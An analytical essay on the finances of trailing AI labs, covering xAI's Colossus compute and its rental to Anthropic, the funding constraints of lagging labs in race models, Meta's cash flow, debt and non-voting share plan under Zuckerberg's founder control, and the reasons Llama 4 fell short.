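xAI used less than half of Colossus's computing capacity in 2025, according to a New York Times report relayed by IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. One likely reason is that few people used Grok. Its website received 3.4% of the world's chatbot traffic in January 2026, compared with ChatGPT's 64.5%, so xAI needed far fewer chips to answer its users' questions.

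The chips in use may also have run inefficiently. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* cites a report by The Information that xAI was achieving about 11% of its chips' theoretical speed, against about 40% at rival labs. At those rates, 200,000 chips at xAI would do as much useful work as 55,000 at a rival. The article does not make clear whether the 11% counts idle chips, so it would be wrong to multiply it by the share of chips in use.

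In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI three months earlier, rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had planned to link the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away and train on all three together, but signals took too long to travel between them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Colossus 1 also had an ageing network, and it mixed several generations of chips, which slows large training runs because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones.

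The mixture arose partly because xAI grew so fast and added whatever chips were newest at each expansion. But the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* overstates the problem by claiming that xAI could not train Grok at Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had no working chips when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so xAI can't have trained that model at the newer site.

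SpaceX also rents out part of Colossus 2. According to its May prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), xAI was training Grok 5 there while Anthropic had access to capacity at both sites. Google signed a contract in June. Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, estimated that the two customers had taken about 205,000 of Colossus 2's 550,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure for August is equivalent to only about 440,000 Blackwell chips, which would make the rented share nearly half.

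Across the two sites, SpaceX was renting somewhat more than half of its computing power to competitors. That would still have left xAI with the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s, twice the capacity of Colossus 1. The rented share has probably grown since then. Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, and that will rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which it expects to do in December 2026.

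### The founders leave

All eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026. Kyle Kosic, who was responsible for infrastructure, went to OpenAI in mid-2024, around the time xAI was building Colossus. Igor Babuschkin, the chief architect of Grok, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm. Greg Yang left for health reasons in January 2026, and Yuhuai Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within a day of each other in February. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026) gives these dates, and The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) reports that Ross Nordeen was the last to go.

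Musk wrote on 13 March that xAI had been badly built the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He also ordered layoffs and sent managers from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the company. Some founders may therefore have left because xAI was already struggling. Most of the departures with known dates came after Grok 4, so they can't explain that model's results, although they may have hurt later models.

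xAI has been buying replacements. It hired two senior engineers from the coding company Cursor in March, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the whole company in August. Musk told Cursor's staff that month that xAI had "fallen behind", according to Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. He had assembled 100,000 chips in four months, but finding people who could make good use of them took longer.

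### How much of the gap the chips closed

Musk had hoped to release Grok 3 by December 2024 and expected it to be the most powerful AI in the world. It came out in February 2025 and never led the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4 scored only three points below GPT-5, which put xAI less than three months behind after two years.

But Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computation as GPT-5, if Epoch AI's rough estimate is right. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, seven times as much effective computing is worth 12 or 13 points on the index, so with methods as good as OpenAI's, Grok 4 should have beaten GPT-5 by that much. It ended up three points behind, so xAI must have got only about an eleventh as much value from each unit of computation.

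That factor of eleven is rough. Each score is uncertain by several points, and xAI may have done fewer calculations than Epoch AI estimated if its chips really were running at 11% of their theoretical speed. The comparison also leaves out the experiments that presumably helped OpenAI train GPT-5 with fewer calculations. A newcomer can't buy the results of such experiments as quickly as it can buy chips.

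xAI then fell further behind, even though its computing power kept growing. On the index published by Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.7 scored 46 when the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, stood at 58. A point on that index is not worth the same as a point on Epoch AI's, so the two gaps can't be compared exactly. Still, 12 points is a wide gap for a company that had about twice as much computing power for its own use as a year before.

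The leaders' computing power was also growing, and some of it came from xAI. Each chip that SpaceX rents to Anthropic goes to a stronger rival instead of xAI. In August 2026 Musk temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*. SpaceX bought Cursor that same month to catch up, even though the chat's name sounds like the discouragement that race models predict.

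In November SpaceX made further cuts, laying off around 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. That month it also announced plans to invest $74 billion in data centres in Arizona and Texas, according to Takvim's *Elon Musk mühendislere patladı*. SpaceX can now earn money from a data centre without training a good model there, so its spending on data centres no longer reliably measures how hard xAI is racing.

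## Where trailing labs get the money

Most race models assume that a firm never runs out of money, but real labs can. A trailing lab may have to stop a project, even one that would repay its cost on average, because nobody will put up the next billion dollars.

The two-stage patent race shows how much a funding limit matters. With a prize of 100, a discount rate of 10% and first-stage research that costs 15 a year, the follower stays in, because a year of that research is worth 18.2. Now suppose its investors will pay for s more years and then stop. The follower might reach the second stage and run out of money before it makes the discovery, so it continues only if

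0.5 × 36.4 × (1 − e^(−1.1·s)) > 15

A follower needs about 19 months of funding to stay in the race. One with 18 months left quits at once, while one with the same technology and a rich parent company carries on.

High borrowing costs have a similar effect. If the research cost 18 a year, the follower would stay in the race at a discount rate of 10% but quit at 12.5%, the interest rate xAI reportedly paid on bonds it sold in mid-2025.

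### Why investors cut a firm off

Investors may stop funding a firm even when it still has good prospects. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) explain why in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*. In their model, a firm needs money in each of two periods, and its investors can't check how much it earns, so it could report low earnings and keep the difference. The investors therefore make the second period's funding depend on a large repayment after the first.

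Suppose the firm needs 10 in each period and earns either 8 or 24, with equal chances. The investors ask for 16 after a good first period and fund the second period only if they get it. A firm that earned 24 has no reason to claim it earned 8, because the profit it can expect from the second period makes up for the larger repayment. The investors make an average profit of 1. But a firm that earned only 8 has to close, even though a second period would cost 10 and bring in 16 on average.

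A rich rival can take advantage of this by giving its own product away. If that raises the chance of a bad first period from 50% to 80%, the firm becomes 30 percentage points more likely to close. A rival that would gain 20 from the firm's closure should be willing to spend up to 6 on the giveaway. Investors who expected this would also expect to lose 0.8 on the same terms, so they would not fund the firm. They could promise to keep funding it after a bad result, but then the firm would have less reason to repay them.

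A lab inside a large company is safer, because the parent company can see the accounts and doesn't have to threaten to withdraw the money. The parent may also be able to give products away. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that Muse, Meta's AI assistant, should stay free for most people, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). A good free assistant limits what OpenAI can charge for ChatGPT, but there is no evidence that Meta intends to deprive OpenAI of funds, and Meta has always attracted users with free products. OpenAI's investors have also kept funding it through large losses, so they evidently don't treat a bad year as a reason to stop.

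### Profits from another division

A company with several businesses has what economists call an internal capital market, in which head office invests one division's profits in another. At Meta, the money comes mainly from advertising. Its apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion in 2025, according to Meta (2026), while Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, lost $19.2 billion on sales of $2.2 billion. Reality Labs' total losses now exceed $80 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta cash flow craters as Zuckerberg doubles down on AI spending* (2026). An independent headset maker with that record would have had great difficulty raising money.

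A parent company can also move subsidies from one division to another. Meta expects Reality Labs to lose about $15 billion in 2027, as it shifts investment to other priorities, mainly AI. Google's cloud business gives it a second source of profits.

This protection lasts only as long as the parent's main business does well. Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) studied how oil companies treated their non-oil businesses when the oil price collapsed in 1986. The companies cut investment in those businesses compared with other firms in the same industries, and the cuts fell mostly on units that the rest of the company had been subsidising. An AI lab funded by its parent's advertising revenue could lose funding in the same way after a bad year for advertising, however good its models were.

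### Spare cash and overinvestment

Jensen was more suspicious of rich parent companies. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), he argued that managers with spare cash tend to invest it badly when they should return it to shareholders, because running a larger company brings them more power and often more pay. His main example was the oil industry of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which kept spending heavily on exploration despite poor returns. He recommended debt as a remedy because managers can't skip interest payments as easily as dividends.

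Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. The figure in company accounts is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, regardless of whether the projects were worth the money.

Meta's behaviour fits part of the argument. It spent $30.1 billion on buying back its own shares in 2024 and $26.2 billion in 2025, but bought back none from October 2025 through June 2026. The money it used to spend on buybacks now helps pay for data centres.

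Investors have reacted much as Jensen would expect. Meta's shares fell by more than 7% after hours in October 2025, when it announced higher spending, according to Mint's *Meta still has a lot to prove in AI race* (2025). In July 2026 they fell by 10% after hours. Microsoft's free cash flow dropped by 23% in the same quarter, yet its shares rose because its cloud business was growing quickly. Investors seem to have objected less to the spending than to the lack of customers paying for it. But Meta's earnings also missed forecasts, so the July fall is a poor measure of that objection.

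### Bonds and the Hyperion data centre

Meta borrowed because its profits and the money it saved by cancelling buybacks were not enough to cover its spending. It raised $29.9 billion from long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025 and $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its long-term debt almost tripled, from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $83.7 billion in June 2026.

Those figures leave out most of the borrowing for Hyperion, a huge data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta announced the financing in October 2025 with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The arrangement has four main parts:

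- A joint venture owns the site. Funds run by Blue Owl hold 80% of it and Meta holds 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion.
- A company on Blue Owl's side raised most of the money by selling bonds that mature in 2049.
- Meta builds and manages the site and will rent it. The leases run for four years at first, and Meta can extend them.
- Meta guarantees the site's value for the first 16 years. If it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit.

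Meta does not count the venture's debt as its own, because it owns only a fifth of the venture and, on its reading of the accounting rules, does not control it. The short leases also keep the recorded rental obligation small. But the bondholders reportedly get about one percentage point a year more than Meta was paying on its own long-term bonds, or close to $300 million a year on the full amount. Meta may also have taken some cash out at the start. Its accounts for late 2025 list $2.55 billion from a "Venture distribution" without naming the venture, and Meta had said it would receive about $3 billion from the Hyperion deal.

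The four-year leases give Meta a way out that it would not have if it owned the whole site. In race-model terms, this makes quitting later less expensive and so continuing now less risky. The guarantee removes much of that benefit, because Meta would be most likely to leave if AI turned out to need far fewer data centres, and the site would then also be worth much less.

### Leasing the chips

Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, so lenders treat them differently. In a chip-backed lease, an investor buys the chips and the lab pays rent for them. If the lab stops paying, the investor can take the chips back and rent them to someone else. In October 2026 SpaceX disclosed a deal of this kind with an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, with principal payments totaling about $40 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*).

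Chips are good security for a loan if one lab fails while the others keep growing, because its rivals will want them, but they are poor security if a slump hits every lab at once. Loans secured by chips suit a trailing lab because lenders don't have to believe that Grok will beat Claude, as long as they believe in the demand for chips.

### Who paid for xAI

xAI had no profitable division to draw on, so it first relied on investors who did believe in Grok, or at least in Musk. These are its main transactions, according to the companies' announcements and, for some of the valuations, press reports:

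| Date | Transaction | Value placed on xAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6 billion of shares | $24 billion |
| December 2024 | $6 billion of shares | about $50 billion |
| March 2025 | Merger with X, paid in shares | $80 billion |
| Mid-2025 | $5 billion of shares and $5 billion of debt | |
| January 2026 | $20 billion of shares | about $230 billion |
| February 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX, paid in shares | $250 billion |

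xAI needed these amounts. It used up $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg, which is more than it had raised in either of its 2024 rounds.

The merger with X, formerly Twitter, gave xAI a source of data and a place to offer Grok, but little spare cash. The deal valued X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt), and X's former owners received about 29% of the combined company. This exposed them to xAI's losses and xAI's investors to X's debt.

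SpaceX was a much stronger parent, with a rocket business and the Starlink satellite internet service. The purchase valued SpaceX at $1 trillion, four times as much as xAI. SpaceX's existing shareholders therefore kept 80% of the combined company and took on 80 cents of every dollar the AI business lost afterward. In exchange for passing on most of their risk, xAI's investors gave up most of any future gain from Grok. Musk controlled both companies, so the price did not come from ordinary bargaining between a buyer and a seller.

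The merger let xAI draw on SpaceX's capital when its own results would have made outside investors hesitate. In Bolton and Scharfstein's model, investors stop funding a firm after a bad period, but SpaceX took over the lab, rebuilt its staff and bought Cursor. Anthropic, a stronger rival, has since covered part of the cost through its rent, originally $15 billion a year.

### Meta runs out of spare cash

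Capital expenditure has taken up a growing share of the cash that Meta's business generates. The figures below come from its annual results, from Meta (2026) for the first half of 2026 and from Meta (2026) for the third quarter:

| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Share | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $91.3 billion | $39.2 billion | 43% | $52.1 billion |
| 2025 | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | 62% | $43.6 billion |
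| First half of 2026 | $64.1 billion | $50.9 billion | 79% | $13.2 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | 106% | −$2.1 billion |

The share was 89% for the first nine months of 2026 and will probably end the year at around 100%. Meta expects to invest $135 billion to $145 billion over the year, which leaves at least $49 billion for the last quarter. If operations generate as much cash relative to revenue as they have so far this year, Meta will spend roughly $10 billion to $20 billion more than it generates in that quarter.

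The outflow in the third quarter was Meta's first in more than a decade. Analysts had expected a larger one, of $9.4 billion, but the shares still fell by nearly 7% the next day. The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default for five years, through contracts called credit default swaps, also rose to a record, according to a CNBC report relayed by World Journal's *Meta自由現金流轉負 新股計畫引發籌資憂慮 市場緊張* (2026). Active trading in swaps on Meta began only in late 2025, so the record covers about a year. On the day Meta reported its results, a New Mexico court gave lenders another reason to worry by ordering the company to pay a $25 billion penalty, according to CNA's *Meta to issue new class of shares* (2026).

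Meta is in no danger of running out of money soon. It held $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, slightly more than its long-term debt. CoreWeave, which rents data centres to AI companies and depends on outside funding, has much tighter finances. Its net interest costs more than doubled in a year, to $1.2 billion for the first half of 2026, and it owes $35.6 billion in loans, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

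Meta's future commitments come to about $825 billion, according to a Reuters report that Almazora cites. That is more than six times the cash its operations generated over the latest four quarters. In May 2026, management showed the board three scenarios, and in all of them Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

More borrowing on that scale could damage Meta's credit rating, so on 26 October the company announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock, enough to pay for about eight months of investment at the 2026 rate. In the first sale, Meta (2026) offered $25 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares. The preferred shares pay 6.5% a year, or about $800 million, and turn into ordinary or non-voting shares in 2029. Meta won't receive the money for the ordinary shares until it delivers them, which it can delay until November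 2027.

Together, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom considered buying up to $5 billion of the ordinary shares in Meta's offering. All three sell chips to Meta, so some of that money would come back to them as orders. Mint's *Meta Platform seeks to raise $95 billion through stock offering* (2026) notes the concern that AI companies are increasingly passing the same money around among themselves.

Meta also wanted to raise money quickly because of its rivals. The board committee that approved a new class of non-voting shares wanted to "secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options", according to a filing quoted in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). The filing named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs could make finance scarcer for each other just by raising so much of it, whereas the rich firm in Bolton and Scharfstein's model drives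 its rival out by damaging the rival's results.

### How much money can explain

A trailing lab needs money to escalate, but the money doesn't have to come from its own profits, and having ample cash doesn't give it a reason to spend more. Apple generates more than $100 billion a year from its operations but chose to license a model. xAI escalated with no profits of its own. Ample cash does help explain why Meta could survive the failure of Llama 4 without asking anyone for funds.

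A rich parent company gives a lab less of an advantage now than it did in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI depended on investors for most of their spending. By November 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at roughly twice its estimated spending on computing. The leaders can also still raise large sums from investors, and even Alphabet, despite its search profits, sold $84.75 billion of equity in June.

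Spare cash does not easily explain Meta's latest decisions either. If managers overinvest because they have money left over, they should slow down when it runs out. Meta instead raised the lower end of its spending forecast in the same announcement in which it reported its first outflow, then sought new shareholders to fund the difference. Analysts expect the company to burn through more than $20 billion in 2027. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said in July that Meta would not reconsider its pace until 2028 or later, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Stock Just Took an Unexpected Hit* (2026).

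## Founder control and executive ambition

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders couldn't make the company reconsider its spending before 2028 even if most of them wanted it to. At most listed companies, unhappy investors can vote out the directors, and a buyer who thinks the managers are wasting money can take the company over. Founder control prevents both. Investors can still sell their shares, which lowers the share price and makes raising money more expensive, but the founder decides whether to respond.

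### How a minority owner gets most of the votes

Meta's two main classes of shares are Class A, which the public owns and which carries one vote per share, and Class B, which carries ten. Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares in April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). On 1 October he owned 13.4% of the company and had 60.6% of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. If Meta lost an entire $200 billion investment, he would bear about $27 billion of the loss, and the other shareholders, who lack the votes to stop such an investment, would bear about $173 billion.

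Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet between them, with little more than a tenth of the shares, according to the company's filings of recent years. They no longer run the company, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, needs their support for his spending and could do without that of the other shareholders.

Elon Musk owns a much larger part of his company. Filings from before SpaceX bought xAI show that he held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. SpaceX paid for xAI in shares, so both figures will have changed. In February 2026, according to *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, 2026), SpaceX was considering shares with extra votes for its stock-market listing, which could keep Musk in control even with a minority stake.

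In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. Its supporters cited the $214 billion of market value Meta lost in October 2025 after investors became alarmed by AI spending, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the proposal lost by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion. Meta does not report how Zuckerberg voted, but he had 3.42 billion votes, and most of them must have gone against the proposal. If they all did, about 85% of the other votes were in favour.

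Again assuming he used all his votes, nearly 80% of the other votes supported his re-election to the board. Most outside investors seem to have wanted more say but didn't want him to leave, so it is far from certain that they would have stopped the AI spending if they could.

### Shares without votes

On 21 October 2026 Meta announced a third class of shares, Class C, which has no votes. Every shareholder would receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share, much as in a two-for-one split. This distribution would not change anyone's ownership or voting power. But Meta could then sell more Class C shares to raise money without reducing Zuckerberg's 60.6% of the votes.

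An estimate in the lawsuits against the plan implies a price of about $350 for each Class C share. If Meta raised $300 billion by selling Class C shares at that price, Zuckerberg's economic stake would fall from 13.4% to 11.5%, but his voting power would stay the same. If it raised the same amount by selling Class A shares before the split, at $700 each, his voting power would fall to about 56%. Meta would have to sell more than $800 billion of Class A shares at that price to reduce his voting power to 50%.

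Zuckerberg could therefore keep his majority for a long time without Class C shares. But he told the board committee negotiating with him that he would not support any large sale of shares that reduced his voting power, according to Rijo. The committee proposed ending his extra votes if he died, left the company or sold much of his stake, but he refused.

Zuckerberg also had a personal reason to want the new shares. A proposed Californian wealth tax could have cost him billions of dollars, and he would have lost ten votes for each Class B share he sold to pay it. *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (Méndez, 2026) reports that he could sell 20% of his Class C shares at once if he promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. During the talks he warned that he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale if there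 was no deal within four days, according to wallstreet-online's *Meta-Chef setzt neue Aktienstruktur durch*.

Class A shareholders had no vote on Meta's non-voting share plan because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026). Some of them sued, and *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs as saying that "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control". Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports that there are now ten lawsuits and that the lead plaintiffs include CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers. A similar challenge led Meta to drop a plan for non-voting shares in 2017, but Google settled a similar case and has had such shares since 2014.

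In November Meta agreed not to issue the Class C shares before the end of a trial that starts on 19 April 2027. This also delays $60 billion of its planned share sales, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. The lawsuits have delayed funding for AI that shareholders could not have blocked by voting.

### Three explanations for the same spending

A founder with this much power might keep spending because he has made a sound long-term bet, overrates his chances, or wants to justify what he has already spent, and any of these reasons can lead to the same budget.

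Suppose a project costs $200 billion now and returns $1 trillion in eight years if it succeeds. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it is worth starting if the chance of success is above 43%. If the chance is 50%, the expected return is worth $233 billion today, and a patient founder should go ahead. Investors who discount at 15% would value it at $163 billion and stop the project. In this case, founder control allows a good investment that impatient owners would reject. Meta defends its share structure by saying that it lets the board and managers focus on the long term.

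But if the true chance is 35%, the project should not start. A founder who believes it is 50% will start it anyway, and nobody can overrule him.

Malmendier and Tate looked for this kind of overconfidence in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), a study of 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They counted chief executives as overconfident if they held on to their stock options for too long. A chief executive's income and reputation already depend heavily on the company, so most should cash in their options once these are valuable enough. The overconfident executives invested more when their companies had plenty of cash and less when they did not, especially at companies that would have needed to sell shares to invest more. This is probably because overconfident executives think the market undervalues their company, so they dislike selling its shares.

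Meta's recent behaviour doesn't fit that pattern well, because it turned to share sales just as its spare cash ran out. The options test doesn't work for Zuckerberg either, since he receives no equity awards and would lose votes if he sold his Class B shares. Class C shares would be a better test. If he could sell them without losing votes but kept nearly all of them, that would suggest he was confident in Meta, though it wouldn't show whether he was right to be.

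The third explanation, escalation of commitment, comes from an experiment that Staw reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should get $10 million for research. The others learned that a previous executive had made the choice. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had since done either well or badly, and asked the student to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

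Students who had chosen a division and learned that it had failed gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave between $8 million and $9.5 million on average. Failure had little effect on how much students gave when someone else had chosen the division, so Staw concluded that people put more money into a failing project partly to justify their own earlier decision. The students were not risking their own money or their jobs, so the result is at best a rough guide to how a founder with billions at stake would behave.

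Spending more after bad news can also be sensible. Suppose the company has spent $100 billion of the $200 billion when the chance of success falls to 30%, with the return still eight years away. It would have been wrong to start at those odds, but spending the remaining $100 billion brings an expected return worth $140 billion. The company should stop only if the chance falls below about 21%. Meta's decision to spend more after Llama 4 disappointed is therefore compatible with all three explanations.

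Other evidence could separate them:

- A sound bettor would have written down in advance what result would make him stop, and would cut spending when that result came. His forecasts would be about right on average, over many projects.
- An overconfident founder's forecasts would be too high from the start, including for projects that other people had chosen.
- A founder trapped by past decisions would mostly overspend on his own failed projects. A successor with the same information would cut them.

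### The $200 billion cheque

Zuckerberg said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in October 2026 that Meta had been about to "write this check for like, I don't know, $100 billion or $200 billion" the year before, and that he had asked Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, whether he was sure it would work. Wang said on the podcast that this was "not clear at all". Susan Li, the finance chief, had warned them more than once that failure would be enormously expensive, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*.

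All three knew the project might fail, which is some evidence against simple overconfidence. But people can admit a risk and still underestimate it, and Zuckerberg gave no odds. He was also speaking on the day Meta released Muse Wonder, a model it presented as being as good as its rivals' best, and past doubts are easier to admit when a bet seems to be paying off. Meta's internal forecasts from 2025 would be much better evidence than the anecdote.

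Mark Zuckerberg may also want things from the race that Meta's other shareholders don't. In an August 2026 essay, he wrote that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, and that if those labs lead, large institutions will gain power over individuals. A founder who believes this could rationally accept a bet that loses money on average because he values winning for its own sake, whereas race models assume that a firm cares only about expected profit. A critic quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) replied that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta. The essay's argument does conveniently favor the company's products.

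### What happened to the metaverse

Zuckerberg has made a bet of this kind before. In 2021 he renamed Facebook as Meta to show his commitment to the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Reality Labs, which makes the headsets, has lost money every year:

| Year | Operating loss of Reality Labs |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion |
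| 2024 | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion |
| 2026, forecast | $18–19 billion |
| 2027, forecast | about $15 billion |

By the end of 2026 these losses will total about $95 billion. In 2025 the division accounted for 18% of Meta's costs and about 1% of its revenue.

A large enough fall in the share price can lead even a founder whom other shareholders cannot outvote to cut spending. In October 2022, Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by a fifth and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. A few days later Meta announced poor results and plans for more spending, and its shares fell by almost 25% in a day. In November it laid off 11,000 people, 13% of its staff, and its capital expenditure fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023.

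But Zuckerberg protected the project he cared about most. Reality Labs' losses grew for three more years, well beyond Gerstner's limit, and are only now beginning to fall. That looks like escalation of commitment, although a patient investor in smart glasses might have done the same. Zuckerberg made the cuts once he had a new priority in AI. Founder control let him choose when to begin the retreat and where to spend the money next.

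If Meta's AI spending followed the same course as Reality Labs, the investors who objected in October 2025 would wait until about 2029 for a cut. But one earlier project is a weak basis for a forecast. AI spending is also already several times larger than Reality Labs' losses ever were, so Meta may not be able to sustain it for as long.

### Companies without a controlling founder

Founder control is not necessary for very heavy spending. Microsoft and Amazon invest in AI data centres on a scale similar to Meta's, and neither has a controlling founder. Jeff Bezos has no more than about a tenth of Amazon's votes, and Bill Gates has a far smaller share of Microsoft's. Either company's chief executive could lose their job if enough shareholders turned against them.

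These two companies are an imperfect comparison with Meta because they rent much of their computing power to customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Shareholders can see the revenue, so the companies' managers need less protection from shareholders. Meta had no such business when it began its build-up and is only now creating one, a platform that will sell businesses access to its models and AI services.

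Apple is in some ways a closer match for Meta. Like Meta, it has a very profitable main business, plenty of cash and no large cloud business, but it has no controlling founder, and it chose to license a model. This difference fits the idea that founder control affects how much a company will spend on AI before customers are paying for it. But Apple also sells the phones on which people use AI, so depending on another company's model is less risky for it.

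## Meta after Llama 4

Meta had several reasons to spend more when Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. It risked depending on a rival's AI, it could learn a great deal from other labs, it had plenty of cash, and nobody could overrule its founder.

### A disputed second place

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, the smaller Scout and the larger Maverick. It also previewed Behemoth, a much bigger model still in training. By Meta's own figures, Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a wide range of benchmarks. Meta also advertised a score of 1417 on the voting website Arena, which ranked second.

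That score came from an experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, which Meta did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but Arena's operators said the company should have made it clearer, and they tightened their rules. The released version ranked 32nd when they tested it. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist but did not run the Llama 4 project, later told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

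Meta postponed Behemoth in May, according to press reports at the time, and never released it.

### What went wrong with Behemoth

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, blame the failure on two design choices, poor data and weak coordination.

One of the design choices concerned attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. The computation this step requires grows with the square of the text's length. To reduce it, Meta split the text into fixed blocks in many of Behemoth's layers, so in those layers the first token of a block could not use any earlier text. Behemoth therefore had trouble when a long chain of reasoning ran past the end of a block.

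The other choice was how to match tokens with experts, the sub-networks that make up most large models today. Such a model uses only a few experts for each token, usually the ones that suit the token best. Meta instead began by giving each expert the tokens that suited it best, which spreads the work evenly during training. But a model in use produces one token at a time, so there are few tokens to divide among the experts. Meta switched to the usual method partway through training, and Patel and colleagues say the result was clearly worse than if it had used that method from the start.

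During the training run, Meta also switched from public web datasets to pages gathered by its own crawler, and struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates. Its researchers were pursuing competing ideas and nobody was in charge of choosing between them, so some went into the model without proper tests.

This outside analysis is compatible with what Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. Bosworth said that Meta had put all of its promising ideas into Llama 3 and had no longer-term research left for Llama 4, so it was behind on reasoning and mixture-of-experts models. A shortage of chips is not the main cause of Llama 4's failure in either account, although Patel and colleagues list computing power among Meta's wider weaknesses.

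A trailing firm's decision to continue depends partly on why it fell behind. If its rivals are better, it can expect catching up to be slow and expensive. If it made mistakes that a better team would avoid, closing the same gap may cost much less.

### Scale AI and the price of researchers

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. The deal valued Scale AI at about $29 billion. Meta had reportedly also tried to buy Thinking Machines and SSI, two start-ups led by former OpenAI executives, but both refused.

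Patel and colleagues consider Scale valuable in its own right because its staff knew how to prepare training data and test reasoning models, two things Meta had done badly. But OpenAI, one of Scale's customers, stopped working with it after the deal. The investment therefore made more sense as a way to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his engineers than as a stake in a growing business.

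On 30 June Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang in charge. Wang was 28 and had built a company, but he was not a research scientist. Zuckerberg's memo named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*).

Meta confirmed the Scale investment and the names of its senior recruits, but not what it offered them. The reported sums vary a great deal:

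- Meta offered packages worth between seven and nine figures to dozens of researchers, and some accepted, according to a press report based on four unnamed people and quoted by Siegler.
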